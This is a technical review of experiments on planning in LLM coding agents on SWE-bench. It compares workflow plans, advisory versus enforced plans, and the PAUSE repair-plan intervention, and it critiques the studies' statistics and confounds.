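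The experiment can't show whether planning works better than reacting to execution feedback, because two of the plan's four steps, reproduction and validation, are instructions to run code and look at the result. Without the plan, the DeepSeek models also stopped collecting much of that feedback. Their lower scores could come from fixing bugs without testing the fixes. A single sentence telling them to test their work might have recovered much of the loss, but the eight settings don't include that control.

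It is less clear how much such tests help stronger models. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* examined runs by six models on Verified and found that each wrote tests about as often on the issues it failed to resolve as on those it resolved. GPT-5.2 wrote almost no new tests and still performed about as well as the top agents. Neither observation is conclusive, because agents may write more tests when an issue is hard, which would hide a benefit, and GPT-5.2 is one of the models that OpenAI found reproducing original fixes from this benchmark.

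The small losses without the plan may be due to chance. GPT-5 mini resolved 34 issues only without the plan. Its overall loss would be significant under McNemar's test if it had resolved at least 53 issues only with the plan, a net loss of 19 issues or 3.8 percentage points. Devstral-small resolved 28 issues only without the plan, so its net loss would have to be at least 17 issues. Even a loss of that size would be weak evidence from one run, because repeated runs with the same standard plan also differed significantly.

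Most of the issues that the agents resolved only with the plan were of medium difficulty. Medium-difficulty issues make up just over half of the benchmark, so this is only weak evidence of where the plan helps most.

### Issues resolved only without the plan

After Liu and colleagues excluded tasks with unstable outcomes, they found few issues that an agent resolved only without the plan: 4 for DeepSeek-V3, 7 for DeepSeek-R1, 16 for Devstral-small and 4 for GPT-5 mini.

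The researchers read the agents' runs on these issues and found a consistent pattern. With the plan, the agent first tried to reproduce the bug and wrote a faulty test. It then patched the code, saw the test fail, and patched again, but the test never passed. Without the plan, the same model did not try to reproduce the bug and wrote a correct patch.

Execution feedback is only as reliable as the test that produces it, and writing a test that captures a bug can be as hard as fixing the bug. Suppose a function should round 2.5 to 2, but the agent misreads the issue and writes a test that expects 3. A correct patch fails this test, so the agent discards it and looks for another.

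The models may also have remembered some of these fixes from training, in which case this harm would matter much less on a new bug.

Some issues that pass the filter were still resolved by luck, and the no-validation setting gives a rough idea of how many. After the same filtering, the agents in that setting resolved 5, 1, 19 and 7 issues that they had not resolved with the standard plan (models in the same order as before). Liu and colleagues inspected these issues, found that the agents had still validated their patches, and attributed the difference to chance. The total is 32 issues, against 31 without any plan. The plan could plausibly do harm through faulty tests, but the counts alone don't show that this happened more often than chance would produce.

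### Leaving out, adding or moving a step

Liu and colleagues argue that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. The table gives their account of how each setting changed the number of resolved issues compared with the standard plan. It leaves out DeepSeek-R1, whose failures had a different cause.

| Setting | GPT-5 mini | Devstral-small | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | Small drop | Small drop | Substantial drop |
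| No reproduction | Notable drop | Notable drop | Drop |
| No validation | Large drop | Smaller drop than with no reproduction | Slight drop |
| Regression tests added | Minimal drop | Minimal drop | Larger drop |
| Summary added | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Reordered | Moderate drop | Moderate drop | 191 to 196 resolved |

GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small provide the best evidence for the claim. Both reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out only reproduction. They seem to have treated the shorter plan as complete and skipped reproduction more often, and they resolved notably fewer issues as a result. GPT-5 mini also did much worse when the plan left out validation, because it normally used that step to catch and improve bad patches before submitting them.

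DeepSeek-V3 fits the claim less well. It resolved substantially fewer issues without a plan than with the standard one, but only slightly fewer with the plan that left out validation, so for this model the incomplete plan was better than none. It seldom validated its patches unprompted, so leaving validation out of the plan had less of that behavior to suppress.

DeepSeek-R1 had very low success rates under several altered plans, but these rates are weak evidence about the quality of the plans. When the plan left out reproduction, the model produced malformed tool calls on 349 of the 497 issues. It wrote the calls as ordinary text instead of in the format SWE-agent can read, so the commands didn't run. After repeated errors of this kind, the harness ended the run.

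DeepSeek-R1 also made malformed tool calls on 413 issues when the plan merely asked for a summary at the end, more than with the plan that omitted reproduction. A request for a summary has almost nothing to do with finding or fixing a bug, and it hardly affected the other models. Most likely, small changes to the prompt disrupt this model's tool use. Counting these failures as harm from a bad plan would greatly overstate the case against incomplete plans.

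Adding regression tests gave the agents more feedback but did not help. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small already ran existing tests, so the instruction to run them added little. GPT-5 mini ran them first, as instructed, while Devstral-small ran them only after looking at the code.

DeepSeek-V3 resolved fewer issues with these steps added. It ran the tests before it knew which part of the project mattered, and the long output seems to have led it to fix the test environment and study results unrelated to the bug. The same tests might have been useful after the patch, when a new failure would point to something the agent had just broken. The experiment added both test runs together, so it can't separate the harm of the early run from any benefit of the late one.

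Moving reproduction after the patch had little effect on DeepSeek-V3. The total number of issues it resolved rose from 191 to 196, but on the issues with stable outcomes its success rate fell from 38.3% to 38%, a difference of about one issue out of 323. The model already tended to patch straight after navigating.

Devstral-small mostly ignored the new order of steps and reproduced the bug before patching. Its success rate still fell moderately. The conflicting instruction may have disrupted its work in some other way, or the drop may be another case of variation between single runs.

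### Reminders every five steps

Liu and colleagues suspected that agents follow the plan less closely as the context fills up, so they had the harness repeat the plan every five steps. All four models then resolved more issues than with the standard prompt. The improvement also held on the issues with stable outcomes, so this is one of the study's more consistent results.

They attribute the improvement to better focus. The reminder brought the agent back to the repair when it had wandered off, for instance into unrelated directories.

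Forgetting the plan explains only part of why agents depart from it, at best. If forgetting were the main problem, reminders should improve compliance most in long runs. Devstral-small's runs contained about 86 distinct actions and GPT-5 mini's about 38, compared with about 15 for the DeepSeek models. But only DeepSeek-V3, with some of the shortest runs, followed the plan more closely with reminders. Devstral-small had little room to improve because it already covered nearly every phase in order. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1 had plenty of room to improve, but with reminders they resolved more issues without following the plan more closely.

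Perhaps any regular reminder of the task would work just as well. An experiment could test this by repeating the issue text every five steps in place of the plan. Without that comparison, the result supports reminding agents what they are doing, but doesn't show that the reminder needs to contain the four steps.

### The check on SWE-bench Pro

Liu and colleagues also ran the models on the 266 Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro to find out whether these patterns depended on a familiar benchmark. The models resolved so few that the researchers kept only the 31 tasks that at least one model had resolved with the standard plan.

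This selection makes the subset a poor test of whether the standard plan raises success rates. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, whatever the prompt. It would resolve about 30 with the standard plan. If researchers kept only those 30 and tried another prompt, the agent would resolve about nine, and the new prompt would seem much worse. Using several models and several runs changes the size of this bias but doesn't remove it. The subset is also so small that one issue accounts for 3.2 percentage points.

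The check is more useful for seeing how the agents behaved. Compliance was 13% lower on average than on Verified. The agents gave up early on writing reproduction tests and relied more on the project's existing tests to check their patches. The DeepSeek models often went back and forth between reading and editing files without reaching validation.

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations, that Pro's tasks are harder and that the models are less likely to have seen them in training. The experiment can't separate the two. They also suggest that the standard plan is too general to guide an agent on issues like these. It includes a step for finding the fault but no information about where the fault might be.

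## Bug fixing with a plan as advice and with a plan that controls execution

SWE-agent's workflow plan is only advice, since the model can ignore it. A harness can instead control the order of the work by giving the model one step at a time. *One Step at a Time* (2026) calls the first kind of plan advisory and the second enforced. Oota and colleagues compared the two on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using a separate task plan for each bug instead of one generic procedure.

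The flat loop had no written plan, and the advisory arm used the same loop with a plan added to its context. In the enforced arms, a program divided the work according to the plan and called the model separately for each part. The same model wrote the plan and carried it out, with the same tools and sampling settings throughout. The experiments used three open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, all some way behind the frontier.

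None of the agents could run the project's tests, because the harness blocked pytest, pip and conda. The prompts for the enforced arms also prohibited writing tests. Agents could search, read and edit files, so their feedback came mostly from the code itself. The experiment therefore shows what a plan adds when an agent has almost no execution feedback, a condition that ought to favour planning. It can't show whether a plan adds anything when an agent does have that feedback.

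### Four ways to enforce a plan

The examples below come from Oota and colleagues' prompts for the four enforced patterns and concern Django, a Python framework for building websites.

In the predefined pattern, the planner turns the issue into two to eight subtasks. The program gives these to an executor one at a time and moves to the next regardless of what the executor reports. In one issue, the email code crashed when the computer's name contained non-ASCII characters. The plan was to find the variable that holds the name, convert its value to an ASCII form, and look for other code that uses the variable.

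The sequential pattern starts with two to five subtasks. After each one, a replanner checks the result and continues, rewrites the remaining subtasks or ends the job. For a request to make Django's ordered set reversible, the planner listed four subtasks: find the class, read it, add a method and reread the file. The plan included a guess at the filename, something like ordered_set.py, which suggests that the planner hadn't read the code yet.

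In hierarchical execution, a model call known as the orchestrator first divides the task into two to four subgoals, such as finding the cause, applying the fix and checking other callers. It marks each subgoal as either a single tool call or something to divide further. Lower-level orchestrators divide the larger subgoals, down to at most three levels, and workers carry out the individual actions. Another model call then summarises the results for the subgoal above. One plan, for a bug in Django's database queries, had four phases: reproduce the bug, locate the cause, implement the fix and verify it. The reproduction and verification phases included running tests, which the harness did not allow.

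In the search pattern, the planner proposes two to four different fixes, and a separate executor tries each on a fresh copy of the project. A judge checks summaries of the attempts against a checklist that the model wrote from the issue alone, and keeps the attempt that meets the most criteria. The judge has no access to the hidden tests.

### Resolution rates

The table gives the percentage of issues resolved, averaged over repeated runs.

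| Arm | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat loop | 38.4 | 17.9 | 12.7 |
| Plan as advice | 36.0 | 22.3 | 12.6 |
| Predefined | 37.2 | 30.3 | 24.7 |
| Sequential | 39.5 | 23.9 | 17.0 |
| Hierarchical | 44.2 | 33.0 | 29.0 |
| Search | 40.0 | 29.6 | 21.1 |

Adding a plan to the context had little effect. DeepSeek's score fell by 2.4 points, Gemma's did not change, and Qwen's rose by 4.4. Qwen's gain may be partly luck, because its flat-loop scores varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 3.4 points).

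Hierarchical execution scored highest for every model, beating the flat loop by 5.8 points for DeepSeek, 15.1 for Qwen and 16.3 for Gemma. These gains are larger than the spread between runs. In their abstract, Oota and colleagues report that DeepSeek improved from 0.36 to 0.44, but 0.36 is its score with the advisory plan, which was lower than its score with no plan.

The difference between advice and hierarchical execution may not come entirely from enforcement, because the plans also differed. In the advisory arm the model picked its own pattern, and DeepSeek and Qwen nearly always picked a sequential or predefined list of four or five steps. Their enforced hierarchical plans averaged about 14 and 9 units, respectively. The enforced sequential and predefined patterns are closer to what these two models wrote as advice, and with those patterns enforcement added only 1.2 to 3.5 points for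 DeepSeek and 1.6 to 8.0 for Qwen.

Replanning, the main difference between the sequential and predefined patterns, seems to have hurt the two weaker models: Qwen scored 6.4 points lower with the sequential pattern than with the predefined one, and Gemma 7.7 lower. DeepSeek scored 2.3 higher, which is within the variation between its runs. Without tests, execution gave the replanner little to use. The prompts also differ in other ways. The sequential planner could write fewer subtasks, and its executor was told that the task was complete once the source fix was in place, which may have encouraged the agent to stop at the first plausible edit. These results are therefore weak evidence against replanning in an agent that can run its code.

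### How often agents kept to an advisory plan

Oota and colleagues also checked whether the advisory plans shaped what the agents did. A rule-based verifier matched each step of the plan to the agent's actions. It counted the plan's structure as kept only if every step it could score appeared in the planned order, though the agent could take other actions in between.

On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek and Qwen kept the plan's structure in roughly a quarter of their runs. They kept 28 to 30% of predefined plans, 21 to 23% of sequential plans and 15 to 17% of hierarchical plans, which were about twice as long. The effect of length is clearer on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores such as washing a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. Depending on the model, agents kept 37 to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5 to 21% of those with six or seven.

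These percentages depend on an unreliable measurement. Two people independently judged 100 ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The verifier's kappa was 0.31 with one of them and 0.34 with the other. Oota and colleagues point out that the verifier disagrees with people about as much as people disagree among themselves, which is some evidence that it isn't badly biased. But with agreement this low, neither the people nor the verifier could judge very reliably whether an agent had followed its plan, even in a game where most steps are as plain as "take the mug". The check with human judges included no coding runs, where a step such as reading the surrounding code is probably harder to match to an action.

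Low compliance also doesn't explain why advice failed to help. An agent that drops a step after reading the code may be correcting a plan it wrote before seeing it. Testing this would require comparing the resolution rates of runs that kept the plan and runs that didn't, on issues of similar difficulty.

Plan quality seems to have mattered little on ALFWorld. A model judge, given only the goal, the tools and the plan, scored each plan from 0 to 3. DeepSeek's sequential and advisory plans both averaged 2.84, but it completed 64% of the chores when a program ran the plan and 48% when the plan was advice. Its search plans averaged only 2.53, yet it completed about 91% of the chores with them. Across individual tasks, the correlation between a plan's score and success never exceeded 0.181, so the score accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in success.

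Most of the average scores were close to the top of the scale, so they varied too little to predict much. A household plan also contains few specifics that could be wrong, because the agent writes it before knowing where the objects are. A repair plan can name the wrong function, and the ALFWorld scores don't show how much that would matter.

### How much the enforced plans controlled

On SWE-bench Verified, agents mostly didn't carry out the "enforced" plans. Oota and colleagues report completion for only one set of runs. In those runs, DeepSeek completed an average of 2.04 of the 13.65 units in its hierarchical plans, the pattern with the best resolution rate, and Qwen completed 2.39 of 9.37. Fewer than one run in a hundred finished the whole plan.

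The prompts help explain this. They describe each hierarchical worker's assigned action as a hint, to be ignored if the fix needs something else. Predefined and search executors get the same instruction. A worker assigned to search for a function definition can therefore go on to repair the bug. Many of the successful fixes presumably came about this way, since the first units of a plan usually involve finding and reading code. The program enforces only the order in which it hands out the hints. Oota and colleagues count these runs as faithful to the plan because the program's records show that order, and they don't put the runs through the verifier.

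So the hierarchical system's gain may come less from its plan than from how the harness calls the model. Each worker gets the original issue again, a narrow assignment, and an instruction to hand over after a few tool calls. This resembles the periodic reminders in Liu and colleagues' experiment, which raised resolution rates without reliably making agents follow the plan. A useful control would call a series of workers in the same way but give each one only the issue. If those workers resolved as many issues, the tree of subgoals would be unnecessary.

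Hierarchical execution also generally used more tokens than the flat loop, the advisory arm or the two simpler patterns, mostly because it called the model more often. Oota and colleagues argue that extra computation can't fully explain the results, because on ALFWorld search beat hierarchical execution while using fewer tokens with two of the models. But on SWE-bench Verified the best pattern was one of the two that used the most tokens, so their argument is weaker there.

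### An unusually weak flat loop

The flat loop's scores are far below what the same models can do in an ordinary harness. Alibaba Cloud reported 73.4% on SWE-bench Verified for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at release, using an agent with a shell and file-editing tools. Qwen scored 17.9% here with the flat loop and 33.0% with hierarchical execution, so enforcing the plan recovered about a quarter of the performance lost to the restricted harness.

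Gemma is an exception. Alibaba Cloud measured 17.4% for it in the same full-featured harness, while it reached 29.0% with hierarchical execution and without tests. Alibaba's figure for a competitor's model may be too low, but this is the best sign in the data that imposed structure can help a weak model more than a better-equipped loop does. Strong models don't seem to need that structure to score well. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent harnesses, lists 82.6% for GPT-5.5 and 82.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple loop. Memorised fixes may inflate scores on this benchmark, however.

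Besides the ban on tests, the agents had very few steps. The appendix sets a single limit of 24 environment steps for all patterns on SWE-bench. DeepSeek's own evaluation in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) allowed 500 steps. *DCAS* (2026), another planning experiment on the same 500 tasks, gave the executor 100 turns whether or not it had a plan.

A limit of 24 model calls probably cut off attempts that would have succeeded. *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a small collection of run records on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, records the model's two attempts at each of ten issues in mini-SWE-agent. Twelve of the 20 runs resolved the issue, and eight of those twelve took more than 24 model calls. The comparison is rough because all ten issues come from one project and the agents in these runs could use calls to run code.

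By default, the harness also discarded the model's earlier reasoning after each turn, although Alibaba Cloud recommends preserving it for agentic tasks and DeepSeek-V4 keeps its full reasoning history while it uses tools. In the flat loop, an agent that worked out the cause of a bug at step three could lose that reasoning by step four unless it had also written the conclusion in a visible message. This should have made a written plan more valuable than usual, because the plan stayed in the context when the reasoning did not. But advisory plans did not help DeepSeek or Gemma.

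Repeated runs suggest why Qwen failed. Its flat loop resolved 17.9% of issues in one run and 38.1% in at least one of three runs. If every issue had the same 17.9% chance, three runs would resolve 44.7% (1 − 0.821³), so Qwen's failures were not far from random. DeepSeek resolved 51.3% in at least one of three runs, well below the 76.6% given by the same calculation, because it tended to fail on the same issues each time. An agent that can't understand a bug should fail on it consistently. Qwen's scattered failures look more like runs that used up their steps or botched an edit. A harness that gives the agent small assignments could prevent some of those failures without improving its understanding of how to fix the bug.

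### Extra attempts and the choice of pattern

Search tried an average of 3.26 candidate fixes per issue with DeepSeek and 3.76 with Qwen. To account for these extra attempts, Oota and colleagues ran the flat loop three times on each issue and had the same kind of judge choose one result.

| Arm | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat loop, one run | 38.4 | 17.9 |
| Search | 40.0 | 29.6 |
| Flat loop, three runs and a judge | 41.0 | 30.4 |
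| Hierarchical, one run | 44.2 | 33.0 |
| Flat loop, solved in any of three runs | 51.3 | 38.1 |
| Hierarchical, solved in any of three runs | 53.8 | 44.9 |

On bug fixing, the competing plans added nothing to repeated attempts. They helped on ALFWorld, where search with DeepSeek reached 91.8%, compared with 52.6% for three flat runs with a judge. An ALFWorld agent looking for a tomato can check a different guess by going to a different room, but several theories about a bug may be of little use if the agent can't test any of them.

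Hierarchical execution kept less than half of its lead when both arms had three attempts instead of one. The gap fell from 5.8 points to 2.5 for DeepSeek and from 15.1 to 6.8 for Qwen. *DeReAct* (2026) adds a critic and other components to a ReAct loop. Its advantage on this benchmark with a Qwen3 model shrank less, from 7.0 points at one attempt to 4.5 at three.

The same problem affects the idea that an agent should choose a different kind of plan for each bug, because nearly all of the apparent benefit came from making several attempts. If a perfect chooser had always picked a pattern that worked, DeepSeek would have resolved 55.2% of issues and Qwen 44.5%, about 11 points more than either managed with hierarchical execution alone. But the perfect chooser has four runs to pick from. When Oota and colleagues repeated the hierarchical pattern three times and counted an issue as resolved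 if any run succeeded, DeepSeek resolved 53.8% and Qwen 44.9%.

One of the examples in their prompts shows how a pattern can seem well matched to an issue by luck. To illustrate each pattern, they looked for issues that only that pattern solved in both runs. For the sequential pattern they used the reversible ordered set issue, which needs one short method, and it is hard to see how replanning could help with that.

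The models also could not tell which pattern suited an issue. When the model chose and the program enforced its choice, DeepSeek resolved 41.5% of issues, Qwen 31.3% and Gemma 25.7%, all less than when they used the hierarchical pattern every time. Oota and colleagues then shuffled DeepSeek's and Qwen's choices among the issues, keeping the number of times each model had picked each pattern. DeepSeek's resolution rate was 0.9 points higher with its real choices than with the shuffled ones, and Qwen's was 0.1 points lower, but neither difference was significant. Showing these two models eight worked examples before they chose changed their resolution rates by between −1.1 and +2.7 points.

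## One repair plan given after investigation and before the first edit

A planner that hasn't read the code has to guess, as one of Oota and colleagues' planners apparently did when it named the file to change. In *PAUSE*, Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026) let the agent investigate the bug first. Their system stops the agent just before it edits any source code, gets one repair plan from a separate model, and then lets the agent continue.

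They chose this moment after looking at 500 recorded runs of Qwen3-coder, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, on SWE-bench Verified. In the median run, the first source-code edit came 60% of the way through the agent's actions. Until then the agent had mostly read files and run commands, including scripts it wrote to reproduce the bug. A plan written at this point is still an upfront plan, because no source file has changed, but the planner can use execution feedback. The experiment therefore tests whether a plan adds anything to the feedback the agent already has.

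### How the plan reaches the agent

The harness checks every tool call before running it. PAUSE blocks the executor's first attempt to change a project source file with the file editor. Edits to scratch scripts outside the source directories go through as usual.

The planner then receives the issue and a transcript of the run so far, without the blocked edit or the reasoning attached to it. It can't open files or use other tools, so it relies on the issue, what the executor has already read or run, and its training. It writes down the likely cause of the bug, the code to change, and the repair it recommends, with reasons.

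PAUSE adds this text to the conversation as a user message. The executor keeps its history, files and tools, and can follow the plan, adapt it or ignore it. It never gets a second plan. In the main experiments, the executor was Qwen3-coder and the planner was GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model.

### Results against no plan and repeated review

Patel and colleagues compared PAUSE with two systems that can give advice many times in one run. One is LivePlan, described in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* by Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), who also ran the workflow-plan experiments. It uses fixed rules to detect ten signs of trouble, such as repeating an action or submitting an untested patch. When one appears, LivePlan sends the agent a stock message or has a stronger model suggest the next step. The other system is the overseer from SICA, an earlier coding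 agent. This overseer is a model that reviews the run on a schedule and decides whether to interrupt.

All three systems used the same executor in SWE-agent, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the advice. The second benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, has 300 tasks in nine programming languages.

| System | Verified, resolved (%) | Advice cost, 500 tasks | Multilingual, resolved (%) | Advice cost, 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
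| No advice | 50.2 | $0 | 28.3 | $0 |
| LivePlan | 61.8 | $26 | 39.3 | $16 |
| SICA overseer | 67.6 | $232 | 44.3 | $160 |
| PAUSE | 65.0 | $26 | 43.0 | $24 |

PAUSE resolved 74 more issues than the unaided executor on Verified and 44 more on Multilingual. The plan cost about five cents per task on Verified and eight on Multilingual. The executor used slightly fewer tokens with the plan than without it, so the gain didn't come from working longer. The resolution rate rose in eight of the nine languages. In Rust, the number of resolved tasks fell from 19 to 16 of 43, and the other two systems also did slightly worse than the unaided executor.

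The differences in success rate between PAUSE and the other two systems are not statistically significant on either benchmark (p-values from 0.11 to 0.71). But the SICA overseer cost about nine times as much as PAUSE on Verified and seven times as much on Multilingual, and the executor used roughly twice as many tokens under the SICA overseer as under PAUSE.

The three systems raised the score by similar amounts, 11 to 17 points, although they help in different ways. One gives a complete repair plan, another suggests next steps when something goes wrong, and the third comments throughout the run. In all three, a weak executor gets help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and this may matter more than whether the help takes the form of a plan.

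### Easy and hard issues

On the 45 issues in Verified that developers expected to take over an hour, PAUSE raised the number resolved from 5 without advice (11.1%) to 12 (26.7%), while SICA reached 8 (17.8%). With counts this small, a few lucky runs could change the comparison.

The resolution rate on hard issues more than doubled, but the gain of 15.6 percentage points was only slightly larger than the 14.7 points on the other 455 issues, where the number resolved rose from 246 to 313. As a share of the issues that the executor failed on its own, the net gain was smaller for hard issues (7 of 40) than for the others (67 of 209).

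Liu and colleagues report that hard issues made up a larger share of LivePlan's gains. By their count, more than half of the additional Verified issues it resolved were hard. This is difficult to reconcile with the benchmark's own labels, which classify only 45 issues as hard. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the executor, LivePlan resolved 68 additional issues, so at least 35 of those 45 would have to be among them. When Patel and colleagues ran LivePlan with Qwen3-coder, it resolved fewer than 12 of the 45. The two groups may have classified the issues differently.

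### The planner's strength and the planning step

To find out why the plan helped, Patel and colleagues restored failed OpenHands runs to the executor's last explicit reasoning step before its first source edit, added a message, and let the executor continue with its remaining budget. Only the message differed between conditions. They did this for 223 failures by Qwen3-coder and 174 by Devstral-small, a second open-weight executor. The table shows how many of these runs then resolved the issue.

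| Message added | Qwen3-coder (223 failures) | Devstral-small (174 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 14 |
| A request to reconsider the last reasoning step | 13 | 17 |
| Plan from the executor's own model | 12 | 20 |
| Plan from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 22 | 12 |
| Plan from Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 | 29 |
| Plan from GPT-5.6 Sol | 79 | 53 |

Qwen3-coder recovered three more issues with a plan from the same model than with no message, and 70 more with a plan from GPT-5.6 Sol. The planning step was the same in both cases, so nearly all of the benefit depended on which model wrote the plan. The same was true when Qwen3-4B used GPT-5.6 Sol's plans for contest problems.

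The test is somewhat unfair to self-planning, because it includes only issues on which the executor had already gone wrong. A second call to the same model with the same transcript will often repeat the mistaken diagnosis. Self-planning might do better at preventing failures in fresh runs, which this comparison doesn't measure.

The condition with no message is also a weak baseline. The executor resumes with its old reasoning still in the conversation, and Patel and colleagues set its sampling temperature to zero, which makes its output less varied, so it will probably make much the same edit again. A live experiment in OpenHands gives a better estimate of how much another try helps. Fresh runs without a plan resolved 46 of the same 223 issues (20.6%), and fresh runs with GPT-5.6 Sol's plan resolved 90 (40.4%). The strong plan therefore roughly doubled the number of recoveries compared with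 starting again, whereas the resumed runs suggest a ninefold increase.

Plans from a weaker model did net harm. Patel and colleagues applied the same procedure to all 500 Verified tasks, counting both the failures that became successes and the successes that became failures. The executor, Qwen3-coder, originally resolved 45.6% of the tasks. It resolved 58.2% with plans from GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 43.4% with plans from Qwen3-30B-Thinking, a reasoning model of about its own size. When it received the weaker model's plans and started over from the original code, it resolved 41.4%.

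Part of this loss comes from simply running the agent again. Of 178 runs that had originally succeeded, 10 failed when the executor resumed without a plan, 10 failed with GPT-5.6 Sol's plans, and 26 failed with the weaker planner's plans. The additional 16 failures are the best evidence in the experiment that a poor plan can cause an executor to fail at a repair it would otherwise have completed.

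### When the planner investigates for itself

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan ran a similar comparison in *DCAS*, with the same Qwen3-coder model as the executor but in Claude Code. Here the planner could explore the project for up to 500 turns, without changing any code, and the executor started only after receiving the plan.

| Source of the plan | Verified, resolved (%) |
|---|---|
| No plan | 42.8 |
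| The executor's own model | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2 and 56.0 (two settings) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8 |

Self-planning looks better here, adding 5.4 points, more than a third of the 15 points that the best planner added. But the model also read much more during the planning phase, and there was no arm in which it explored for as long without writing a plan. In two other harnesses, self-planning added 1.4 and 1.8 points, or seven and nine issues out of 500, differences that could easily arise by chance in single runs.

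The paper attributes the larger gain with Sonnet to the quality of Sonnet's plans alone, but those plans also included what Sonnet had found when it searched the codebase.

They then trained the executor on 576 successful runs by GLM-4.7, another open-weight model. Training on the planning phases alone raised the executor's score from 42.8% to 53.8% when it wrote no plan. This trained model scored 53.2% when asked to write a plan first. It had apparently learned something useful about how to approach a bug, and didn't need to write a plan to use it. Writing a plan did help a version trained on both the planning and repair phases, raising its score from 52.8% to 55.8%.

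Sonnet 4.5's plans worked better than those of Opus 4.5, although Opus is generally the more capable model. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that Sonnet spells out steps that a small executor can follow, but they didn't test this. The gap of 9 to 18 issues comes from single runs.

In *SWE-Manager* (2026), guidance from a small model helped a larger one. Gemini 3 Flash resolved 96 of 198 issues by itself and 110 with guidance from an 8-billion-parameter model trained to select among competing repair proposals and combine them. With guidance from an untrained model of the same size, it resolved 97. The training clearly mattered, but the small model had several proposals to work from, so some of the information in its guidance came from other models' work on the issue.

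### Diagnosis, planning and memory

A repair plan contains a diagnosis and a course of action, and GPT-5.6 Sol could be better at either. Two further experiments suggest that the diagnosis matters a good deal.

In one experiment, Patel and colleagues replaced the planner's text with reasoning taken from a successful run on the same issue. They inserted it into a failed run just before the first source edit and let the executor try three times. The executor succeeded at least once in 64 of 97 cases, and all three times in 41. So a small executor could often complete a repair when given the reasoning behind a correct one. In about a third of the cases it failed all three times, which puts some limit on how much any plan can help it.

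In the other, from *Self-Abstraction from Grounded Experience for Plan-Guided Policy Refinement* (2025), Hayashi, Pang and colleagues told GPT-5 mini where in the code each fix belonged, but not what to change or in what order. This raised its score on Verified from 58.6% to 64.4%. Most of the gain disappeared when they mixed the true location with other plausible ones and the agent had to work out which was right. The score was then 59.0%.

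GPT-5.6 Sol, the planner, may also have remembered some of the fixes, as GPT-5.2 did. Patel and colleagues checked that no solutions leaked into the runs, but they can't tell what was in the planner's training data. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol for a plan from the issue text alone, with no transcript, would have given some idea of how much it contributed from memory. Having it write the patch too would have shown whether using a separate executor had any benefit besides a lower price.

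### Moving the plan earlier or later

Patel and colleagues argue that the first source edit is a good time to plan, because earlier the planner would have too little evidence and later the executor would already have built on its own mistakes. To test this, they cut the same failed runs at four points, asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a new plan at each, and gave the executor the same number of further steps.

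The table shows results for the 161 issues that could be restored and graded in all four conditions. The last two columns compare each alternative with the PAUSE checkpoint on a larger set of 167 to 207 shared issues.

| When the plan arrived | Recovered, of 161 | Recovered only here / only at the PAUSE checkpoint | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 20% of the actions | 43 | 15 / 26 | 0.12 |
| At the PAUSE checkpoint | 56 | – | – |
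| Immediately before the first source edit | 50 | 14 / 20 | 0.39 |
| After 90% of the actions | 50 | 16 / 20 | 0.62 |

The early plan did worst, which fits the argument, but none of the differences is significant, so the gap could be chance. A smaller check on 29 runs compared the checkpoint with one before a later source edit, and the executor recovered 15 issues from each.

The best-scoring point also differs slightly from the one PAUSE uses in a live run. For recorded runs, the checkpoint is the executor's last explicit reasoning step before the edit, which may come several actions earlier. In a live run, PAUSE steps in when the executor requests the edit. The closest match in the table is the third row, where giving the plan recovered 50 issues, no more than waiting until the run was nearly over.

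The timing of the plan mattered little. Plans that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote after only a fifth of the actions recovered about three quarters as many issues as those written at the best point. The first few files the executor opened may have contained most of what the planner needed, or the planner may have got most of it from the issue and its own knowledge. None of the four conditions had a plan written before any investigation, so the experiment doesn't show how a planner would do with the issue alone.

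LivePlan's results also suggest that advice can help early in a run. In all 244 cases where LivePlan turned a failure into a success, the first piece of advice arrived within the first third of the run. But LivePlan steps in whenever its rules detect trouble, so these results don't compare early advice with late advice.

### Runs in which the plan never arrived

PAUSE depends on the executor using the file editor. An agent with a shell can also change a file with a command or a short script, which PAUSE doesn't block. Thupakula (2026), in *Before the First Edit?*, checked the published records of the PAUSE runs to see how often the plan arrived.

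| Harness and benchmark | Runs that received a plan | Issues resolved, without and with PAUSE |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Verified | 465 of 500 | 251 → 325 |
| SWE-agent, Multilingual | 288 of 300 | 85 → 129 |
| OpenHands, Verified | 486 of 500 | 227 → 311 |
| Pi, Verified | 260 of 500 | 185 → 215 |

Pi is a minimal terminal agent, and almost half of its runs had no plan. PAUSE never intervened in 239 of them, yet 136 of these ended with changes to an existing Python file. The records show that Qwen3-coder often called Pi's editor with badly formatted input, got an error, and switched to shell commands. In 128 of the 136 runs, the editor had returned an error for a file that the agent later changed.

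In SWE-agent, 22 runs edited a Python file through the editor without triggering PAUSE. Of these, 19 were on pytest, a testing tool whose code directory was apparently missing from PAUSE's list of source directories.

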